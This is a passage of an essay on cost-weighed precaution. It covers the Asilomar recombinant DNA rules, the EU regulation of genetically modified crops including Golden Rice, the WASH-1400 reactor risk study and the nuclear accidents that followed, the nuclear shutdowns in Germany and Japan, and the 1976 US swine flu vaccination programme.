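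About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with "absolutely no hazard". This was a poor question for setting policy, because someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at one in a billion would both have to answer no. Watson wanted to end the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed.

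Fear of outside control also affected the outcome. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government would insist on a say. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' provisional statement.

The agreement let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

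| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals in bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
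| High | Work that could create a severe disease | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and outgoing air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Conference participants wanted some experiments to wait until better containment existed. These included copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The statement called its risk levels interim and recommended yearly meetings to reassess them. It also urged research into whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, because little was known about this.

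The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, preferred guidelines to legislation. As the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains, NIH could enforce guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, and they were easier to revise than a law. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

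### How biologists tested the danger

Survival in the gut was the first step in the feared chain of events that biologists could test. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* isolated at Stanford from a patient in the 1920s and kept in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not enable K-12 to cause an epidemic.

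Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, meanwhile weakened K-12 further. His group's strain, chi-1776, could not make two substances it needed to grow, one of them an ingredient of its cell wall. A laboratory could supply both, but the gut would not, and bile would also kill the bacteria. In 1976 NIH certified the strain under a standard that replaced a vague worry about escape with a testable limit, allowing no more than about 1 in 100 million bacteria to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

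Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested whether bacteria could deliver a tumour virus to an animal. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters, and worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Their team inserted the complete viral DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. They checked the mice for antibodies against polyoma, which would reveal an infection.

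Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice by either route. Purified DNA could infect mice if an enzyme had first cut the viral DNA free of the plasmid, or if the plasmid carried two copies end to end, from which a mouse cell could recover one complete viral ring. Even then, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus. The experiment was a demanding test because it used a whole virus and a highly susceptible animal. The results suggested that splicing viral DNA into *E. coli* made the DNA safer to handle.

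It did not settle every question, because a tumour may need only some of a virus's genes, while an infection needs the complete virus. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports that cutting the viral DNA within one gene made it markedly more likely to cause tumours in newborn hamsters. The experiment used DNA without bacteria, so it did not reproduce the feared accident, but it showed that a broken virus could be more dangerous than an intact one, which few people would have guessed.

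The absence of accidents was weaker evidence than the tests of survival and infection. In a draft letter of February 1978, Berg noted that more than 250 studies had shown no harm to people or the environment. If each study had carried a 1% chance of visible harm, the probability of seeing none in 250 studies would have been only about 8%. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per study, however, it would have been 78%, so the clean record was little evidence against a risk that small.

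NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* from January 1979. *Science* did not publish the main polyoma results until that March, so the first relaxation relied mostly on the evidence about K-12 and on the safety record. In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

### What the caution cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, but the restrictions that followed hindered researchers more. Fredrickson recalls their dismay when a working group at Asilomar assigned many experiments with animal genes to high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the work required the strictest containment. Contamination left the team with rat insulin genes instead. Genentech, then a young company, avoided the restrictions by building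 its insulin gene from chemicals and succeeded that year.

The caution also delayed the evidence that could justify ending it. Fredrickson notes that answering the scientists' questions would require the experiments they had classed as hazardous. Rowe and Martin showed that maximum containment was unnecessary, but they had to run their experiments in a maximum-containment laboratory.

Berg had doubts. In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted raising the alarm. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would do given the choice again. He told a senator that the political struggle had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and his 1978 draft described the original fears as exaggerated. Watson called the affair "hopelessly overblown". Berg later grew proud of Asilomar, and David Baltimore, another signatory, believes things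 would have been much worse without it.

Under the cost rule, the moratorium was a reasonable decision. It deferred only some experiments, for less than a year, when no one could rule out a self-spreading disease. The case for the later restrictions weakened with each year of evidence. Specialists had largely dismissed the danger from K-12 by 1977, but researchers had to wait until 1979 for the restrictions to be eased. Grace finds that the precautions were useful only if the risk was real, the main exception being a general improvement in laboratory safety. Molecular biologists had been pipetting viruses by mouth and handling them on open benches.

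### Crops and the European rules

Crops are grown in open fields, where their pollen and seeds can spread, so laboratory containment could not be the only safeguard. In 1990 the European Community adopted a directive that required official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism. The requirement depended on how the plant was produced, so a breeder needed consent after inserting a single known gene but not after altering genes at random with radiation.

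From late 1998 to 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new modified crops, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. The European Food Safety Authority now assesses each crop, and national governments then vote on whether to approve it. They seldom reach the required majority either way, so the European Commission usually decides. The chemical company BASF first applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato with starch for industrial use. The EU approved it in 2010, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998.

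Approval is expensive elsewhere too. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large seed companies for the industry group CropLife International and found that bringing a new modified trait to market took an average of 13 years and $136 million, including about $35 million to meet regulatory requirements around the world. The companies had an interest in showing that regulation was costly, and about three quarters of the money went on other things. But $35 million is a very large sum for a public institute with a crop for poor farmers, even if a company that will sell maize seed on several continents can easily afford it.

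Golden Rice is the best-known crop of the second kind. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the crop.

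That estimate assumes that Golden Rice was ready in the early 2000s, but the 2000 version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading version yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, not activists, caused most of the delay. The estimate also depends on how many people would have grown and eaten the rice, and how much vitamin supplements would have reduced the deficiency anyway.

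Even so, the harm from caution could be large. If regulation and opposition caused only a tenth of the estimated loss, that would still be 140,000 years of healthy life in one country. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, when few technical obstacles remained, but a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024 on precautionary grounds.

The expected harm to health has not appeared. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten few, and found no difference that suggested harm. The comparison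 could miss a small or slow effect but would probably reveal a large one.

The committee did find that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides farmers used with some modified crops, and that this resistance had become a major agricultural problem. It also found no sign that the technology had sped up the long-run growth of US crop yields. It recommended that regulators examine a new plant's traits, whatever method produced them.

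### The argument from ruin

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof of harm is not enough reason to allow a dangerous activity. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors gave a forceful version that applies only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, which they call ruin. In their view, a nuclear accident does only local damage, so ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough. A modified plant can reproduce and spread, and the world's farms are closely connected, so a mistake might affect the food supply everywhere.

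Their mathematical point concerns repetition. If each release of a new organism has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a thousand releases carry about a 10% risk of ruin, and ten thousand carry about a 63% risk. No benefit from earlier releases can compensate for ruin, because nobody would be left to benefit. Taleb and his co-authors therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the organism, and regard years without harm as poor evidence of safety.

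The formula is correct, but it gives no reason to think that p is 1 in 10,000. If p is 1 in 10 billion, 1,000 releases carry a risk of 1 in 10 million. The risks are also not identical and independent, because an insect-resistant maize that cannot survive without farmers poses a different risk from a plant that could invade wild land.

Conventional breeding has also produced system-wide failures. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most farmers had planted hybrids into which conventional breeders had introduced the same inherited weakness. Taleb and his co-authors argue that traditional breeding works slowly and locally, which gives nature time to eliminate mistakes. But that description does not fit the 1970 hybrids or plants bred with radiation, which European law largely exempts from its rules on modified crops.

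Sunstein objects more broadly that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. Taleb and his co-authors can reply that malnutrition, however terrible, is not ruin in their sense. That reply holds only if the crop could really cause ruin, and to show this they need a plausible mechanism as well as the formula. Their argument is strong against an organism engineered to spread through wild populations, but it is a weak reason to delay rice whose added nutrient is already common in carrots.

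### Why one rule was easier to revise

The form of the rules affected how easily they could be changed. NIH could change its guidelines by administrative decision, and after 1978 it did so every few months. Changing an EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on modified organisms covered gene-edited plants, including those with only small changes to their own DNA. Negotiators did not reach a provisional agreement to exempt many such plants until December 2025.

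The two sets of rules also burdened different people. The biologists who lost time under the NIH rules also advised on revising them, so they had the motive and the influence to get them relaxed. Europe's rules burdened seed companies, farmers and people in poor countries, while shoppers gained little from crops designed to save farmers work. In *Innovation and biotechnology*, an editorial for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, Smyth and Pavlovich blame activists for "needless regulations" and link the barriers to hunger among hundreds of millions of people. They don't estimate how much of that hunger modified crops would have prevented, and war and poverty are more obvious causes.

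Evidence could also settle more of the debate over recombinant DNA than of the debate over modified crops. Biologists could test whether K-12 survived in the gut. Many opponents of modified crops also object to corporate control of seeds or to industrial farming, which feeding trials cannot address. Asilomar's organizers had avoided this difficulty by excluding social questions and biological weapons and by inviting mostly molecular biologists. The activist group Science for the People complained at the time that the profession could not regulate itself wisely without the public.

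Historians and scientists still disagreed about that choice when some 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025. The historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts there: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elite's attempt to escape oversight (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). There is evidence for each. The scientists stopped voluntarily, some restrictions outlasted their justification, and the wish to avoid legislation influenced the vote.

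The meeting did not settle how to regulate organisms designed to live outside laboratories, although participants discussed environmental safety levels modelled on containment levels. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out very few people could do this work in 1975, so an agreement among them could control it. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he doubts that such a meeting could succeed again.

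The recombinant DNA scientists pass all three tests, though they gave no probabilities and relaxed their rules a year or two late. The European crop rules began as a defensible precaution against an unfamiliar technology, but they fail the third test and probably fail the second for crops with a long safety record.

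## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

Nuclear engineers had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, a method they call probabilistic risk assessment. They could not measure it by deliberately melting down hundreds of reactors, whereas biologists could test altered bacteria by feeding them to mice. The method remains the most thorough attempt to estimate the probability of a disaster before it has happened, and later accidents have provided some evidence of how accurate the estimates were.

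After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive atoms in its fuel keep releasing heat as they decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel reaches roughly 2,800 °C, melts, and may release radioactive material.

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to estimate how often a major reactor accident would happen. One approach implied an accident every 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Another gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC published neither estimate. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He proposed calculating the probabilities of a very large number of chains of component failures and adding them up (Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

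### How the trees work

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a leaking pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to its possible causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of faults when any one of them could cause the failure (a good approximation when the probabilities are small), and multiplies the probabilities when the faults must occur together.

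Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core. A pump fails if its motor fails, which happens in 6 of 1,000 starts, or if its valve sticks, which happens in 4 of 1,000. Each pump therefore fails about 1 time in 100. Cooling is lost only if both pumps fail, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Multiplying by the chance of a leak gives one core melt in 10 million reactor-years. A full study repeats this for every path that ends in a melt and adds the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, gives a typical total of 3.8 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, or one in about 26,000 reactor-years, in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*.

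Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If, 1 time in 1,000, a maintenance crew has left the valves shut on every pump, the chance of losing all cooling rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

| Emergency pumps | Chance of a melt per reactor-year, independent failures only | Chance of a melt with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 900,000 |
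| Three | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |

The shared cause raises each pump's failure rate by only a tenth, but in a plant with two pumps it makes a meltdown eleven times as likely. An analyst who leaves out the maintenance crew would calculate that a third pump makes the plant 100 times safer, when it actually reduces the risk by about 9%.

### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. At the central estimate, a country with 100 reactors could expect a core melt about once in 200 years.

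Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. They estimated that 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people. The executive summary gave the same probability for a meteorite killing that many people in an American city.

That comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Another table in the same summary listed 170 fatal cancers a year among the delayed effects of an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year. Most of these cancers would occur over a few decades, so the total could run to several thousand. The summary's graphs left these deaths out, and the stated reason was that no comparable figures existed for fires or dam failures.

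### The Lewis committee

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review committee, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was much larger than a factor of 5.

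Their clearest example was how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 came from a cause that disabled all three, they would fail together once in a million. The team did not know which model was right, so it took the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) and reported one in a billion.

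Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd, because nobody believed the rods were perfectly independent, yet it reduced the answer by a factor of a thousand. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million. The models' estimates differed by a factor of a million, which the final figure did not show.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a single cause could disable separate safety systems. The fire damaged cables serving many of them. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and were relying on a pump designed for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. WASH-1400 had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

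The study's appendix estimated how close Browns Ferry had come to a core melt by assuming that the last four valves were equally likely to fail at any moment. On that assumption, they had a 63% chance of failing sooner than they did. In reality, they failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that travels 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

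Some of the study's errors exaggerated the danger. It made little allowance for operators improvising, as those at Browns Ferry had, and many of its uncertain inputs came from regulators who habitually assume the worst. A report for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, argued that these errors outweighed those that understated the danger. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study had overstated the risk by a factor of 12, although it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. At the other extreme, the physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, doubted that the method could show with confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience alone could prove. That experience then amounted to a few hundred reactor-years.

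Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that the committee had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but believed the group had greatly understated the uncertainty. This was a fair criticism of a number that officials had used to reassure the public. It also applies to the collider physicists' risk bounds, which did not account for the chance that the argument behind them was wrong.

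On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the committee's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the agency withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. But the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), written by the agency's historian, quotes a later head of reactor regulation who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

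### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and failed to close, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. The reactor's emergency pumps started automatically. The operators, trained to avoid overfilling the system, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

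The accident also involved a shared failure like the one in the worked example. Someone had apparently left two valves shut, and these blocked the water from all three of the plant's emergency feedwater pumps for the first eight minutes. This probably did not change the outcome, but it added to the operators' confusion.

WASH-1400 had drawn attention to the main elements of the Three Mile Island accident. It found that small leaks were much more likely than the rupture of a large pipe and could have the same consequences, and that human error contributed substantially to the risk. The NRC nevertheless concentrated on large ruptures when it licensed plants. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

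The commission also listed more specific warnings:

- In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.
- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote that at full power the fuel might well have been damaged.
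- An NRC official and an engineer at another utility separately identified the danger more than a year before the accident.

Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed clear instructions on to the plants. In *Three Mile Island*, the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations and concluded that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

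By the cost rule, the NRC should have acted. The commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. A letter telling operators how to recognise a stuck valve would have cost almost nothing, while even a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that loss was worth $1 million.

The Three Mile Island accident was a poor test of WASH-1400's probability for a core melt. The commission wrote that, on WASH-1400's figures, "such an accident should have been expected" in the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That makes sense if the accident is counted as a small leak, but WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implied only about a 2% chance in 400 reactor-years. In 1979 nobody was sure that much of the fuel had melted. Cameras and samples showed in the 1980s that nearly half the core had.

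The consequences were closer to what Rasmussen's team had expected of a typical meltdown. Less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while millions remained inside the plant. Pigford, a member of the commission, argued in *Supplemental View* that the equipment had contained the radioactivity better than earlier studies, including WASH-1400, had suggested.

The accident revived risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman described it as important for licensing, designing new reactors and setting inspection priorities. The agency now combines such probabilities with engineering judgement. Used this way, the method mainly helps engineers decide what to fix first, so ranking the dangers matters more than calculating an exact total.

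### The record through Fukushima

In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who assumed the generators would fail independently would have thought it almost impossible to lose nearly all of them at once. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the events that could cause many failures together. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not raised the defences.

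By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The rate of melts depends on what one counts.

| What is counted, to March 2011 | Reactor-years (approximate) | Rate by accident | Rate by reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, among all power reactors | 14,500 | 3, or 1 in 4,800 | 5, or 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus four smaller fuel melts | 14,500 | 7, or 1 in 2,100 | 9, or 1 in 1,600 |
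| Light-water reactors worldwide | 11,000 | 2, or 1 in 5,500 | 4, or 1 in 2,800 |
| Light-water reactors in the United States | 3,600 | 1, or 1 in 3,600 | 1, or 1 in 3,600 |

The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima count separately when calculating how often a given reactor melts down. But the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they provide little more evidence for testing an estimate than one accident would.

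WASH-1400 covered only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the chain reaction. Chernobyl had a different design and no Western-style containment building, so the study's defenders can reasonably exclude it. The four smaller melts, at Fermi 1 near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, were also in other types of reactor.

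With so few events, adding or removing one accident changes the rate greatly, and a count that ends just after an accident makes the rate look high. In the decade after the 2011 accident, reactors ran for about 4,000 more reactor-years without a meltdown, which lowers the worldwide rate to roughly one accident per 6,000 reactor-years. Operators also improved their plants after each disaster, with better training after 1979 and portable pumps and generators after 2011. The old record therefore probably overstates the present danger.

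Even so, the record suggests that the true average was probably several times higher than the headline estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents by March 2011 was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. At one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of Rasmussen's range, the expected number was 3.6. The industry's claim that the estimate was 12 times too high fits the record even less well. It implies less than one melt in 100,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of two or more accidents among the world's light-water reactors was below 1%.

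### Germany's phase-out

Four days after the tsunami, the German government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down. Parliament soon made the closures permanent and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest, and the last three closed in April 2023. By the crude count above, Fukushima raised the number of major accidents from two to three, which would justify raising the estimated danger by about half. The increase should have been smaller for German reactors because they were not at risk from a Pacific tsunami.

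In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures. They used hourly power plant records from 2010 to 2017 and a machine-learning model that predicted each plant's output from conditions such as demand and fuel prices. They compared output under the closures with estimated output if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

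Burning coal releases fine particles and gases that damage the heart and lungs. In their 2019 working paper, Jarvis and his co-authors estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths. For comparison, a group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation.

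The cost rule can be used to work out how dangerous the reactors had to be for closing them to be worthwhile. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion. Suppose a German disaster would cost €200 billion, and the policy closed ten reactors. To justify a phase-out costing €3 billion a year, each reactor would need a 1 in 670 chance of disaster per year. At €8 billion a year, it would need a 1 in 250 chance. The highest rate in the table above is 1 in 1,600, and that includes meltdowns that did little harm outside the plant. An accident near a large German city might cost far more. If it cost €1 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 3,300 would justify spending €3 billion a year, so someone who assumes both a very costly accident and the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost could defend the policy.

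There are good objections to the estimate of deaths. Jarvis and his co-authors had to infer the deaths from pollution levels, because no death certificate can identify a victim of a particular power plant. They also had to assume how much wind and solar power Germany would have built anyway. If the decision to leave nuclear power increased support for renewable energy, it did less harm than they estimated. The policy was also not simply a panic. A 2002 law had already limited the reactors' lifetimes, and the government had extended them only a few months before Fukushima. Some of the reactors that closed in 2011 would soon have closed under the old law. These points reduce the harm attributable to the reaction to Fukushima, but they do not make closing working reactors before coal plants beneficial.

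### Japan's electricity prices

Japan took its reactors offline one by one for inspection and did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two later ran for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) by comparing electricity use and deaths across regions and over time, taking account of temperature. Electricity prices rose by different amounts because some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Cold strains the heart and lungs, and many Japanese homes use electric heating.

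They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. If the death rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that stopping nuclear production had killed more people than the accident.

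That conclusion depends on the extrapolation. The estimate for the 21 cities alone is slightly below the accident's combined toll of 1,362, and the official count of deaths linked to the disaster's aftermath in Fukushima prefecture later passed 2,300. Smaller places may also have responded differently to higher prices. The government was also urging people to save electricity at the time, which makes the effect of price harder to isolate. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied that campaign and found that it increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. Their result supports the broader point that a shortage of electricity can kill. Neidell and his co-authors also left out deaths from burning more fossil fuel, which would add to the toll.

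After a tsunami overwhelmed one plant's defences, regulators had good reason to check the others before restarting them. The case for keeping nearly every reactor shut for years was much weaker, especially for plants on safer sites. The evacuation protected some people from radiation, but frail patients died because staff moved them out of hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry.

Rasmussen's team estimated the probability fairly well but greatly overstated how precise the estimate was. The NRC corrected that claim before the Three Mile Island accident but didn't act on the study's practical warnings until after it. Germany's reactor closures fail the second test on most plausible assumptions, and Japan's long shutdown probably does too.

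## Swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020

In both 1976 and early 2020, officials had little time to decide how to respond to a new respiratory virus that might cause a disaster. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Unlike a mistaken reactor shutdown, the vaccinations could not be reversed. In early 2020 many governments and newspapers waited for proof that Covid-19 would become a pandemic, which it did.

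### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 a recruit with a respiratory illness at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, reported swine flu in samples from him and three other soldiers. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which the next administration's health secretary commissioned, gives the fullest account of what followed.

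CDC's scientists had several reasons to worry. The virus had apparently passed between people, which swine flu had seldom done since the 1920s, and few people under 50 probably had antibodies to it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Many also expected a new pandemic about once a decade. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading flu specialists, argued this in the *New York Times* the day after CDC got its result, based on just three outbreaks 11 years apart.

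Other evidence was more reassuring. Investigators confirmed only 13 cases of illness at Fort Dix, although blood tests suggested that a few hundred other recruits had caught the virus. They searched for weeks in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no further spread between people.

CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of its members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, while Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not argue about these numbers at the meeting. Some may have had the same figure in mind for both the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be severe. Multiplying two chances of 2% gives a 1 in 2,500 chance of both.

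The warnings grew stronger as they moved up through the government. On 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official had told him it was unknown. He reasoned that an unknown probability was greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify action.

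Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that party politics drove the decision, but several advisers had other reasons to favour it. Kilbourne wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, the dean of a school of public health, saw "an opportunity to strike a blow for epidemiology". Such hopes gave the committee little incentive to look for weaknesses in the plan, though they don't prove motivated reasoning.

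### The decision to make the vaccine and the decision to use it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed to know within about two weeks whether to order more eggs. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. The decision whether to inject it in the autumn could wait, but Sencer's memorandum presented both steps as a single choice of "go or no go". On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a group of scientists for objections, heard none, and announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

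One member of the vaccine committee, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, had wanted to separate making the vaccine from giving it. He asked at what point, given the progress of the disease and of the preparations, the government would stop and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg regard this as the great missed opportunity. They think the government should have made the vaccine at once but started injections only after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The 1% threshold for asteroid warnings is a trigger of the same kind.

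Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while flu made people ill within days, and air travellers could spread it across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Kilbourne's *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* still defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling. Leading sceptics in the states, however, told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

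Injections began on 1 October, after disputes over legal liability and children's doses. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in under three months, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. During those months doctors found just one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

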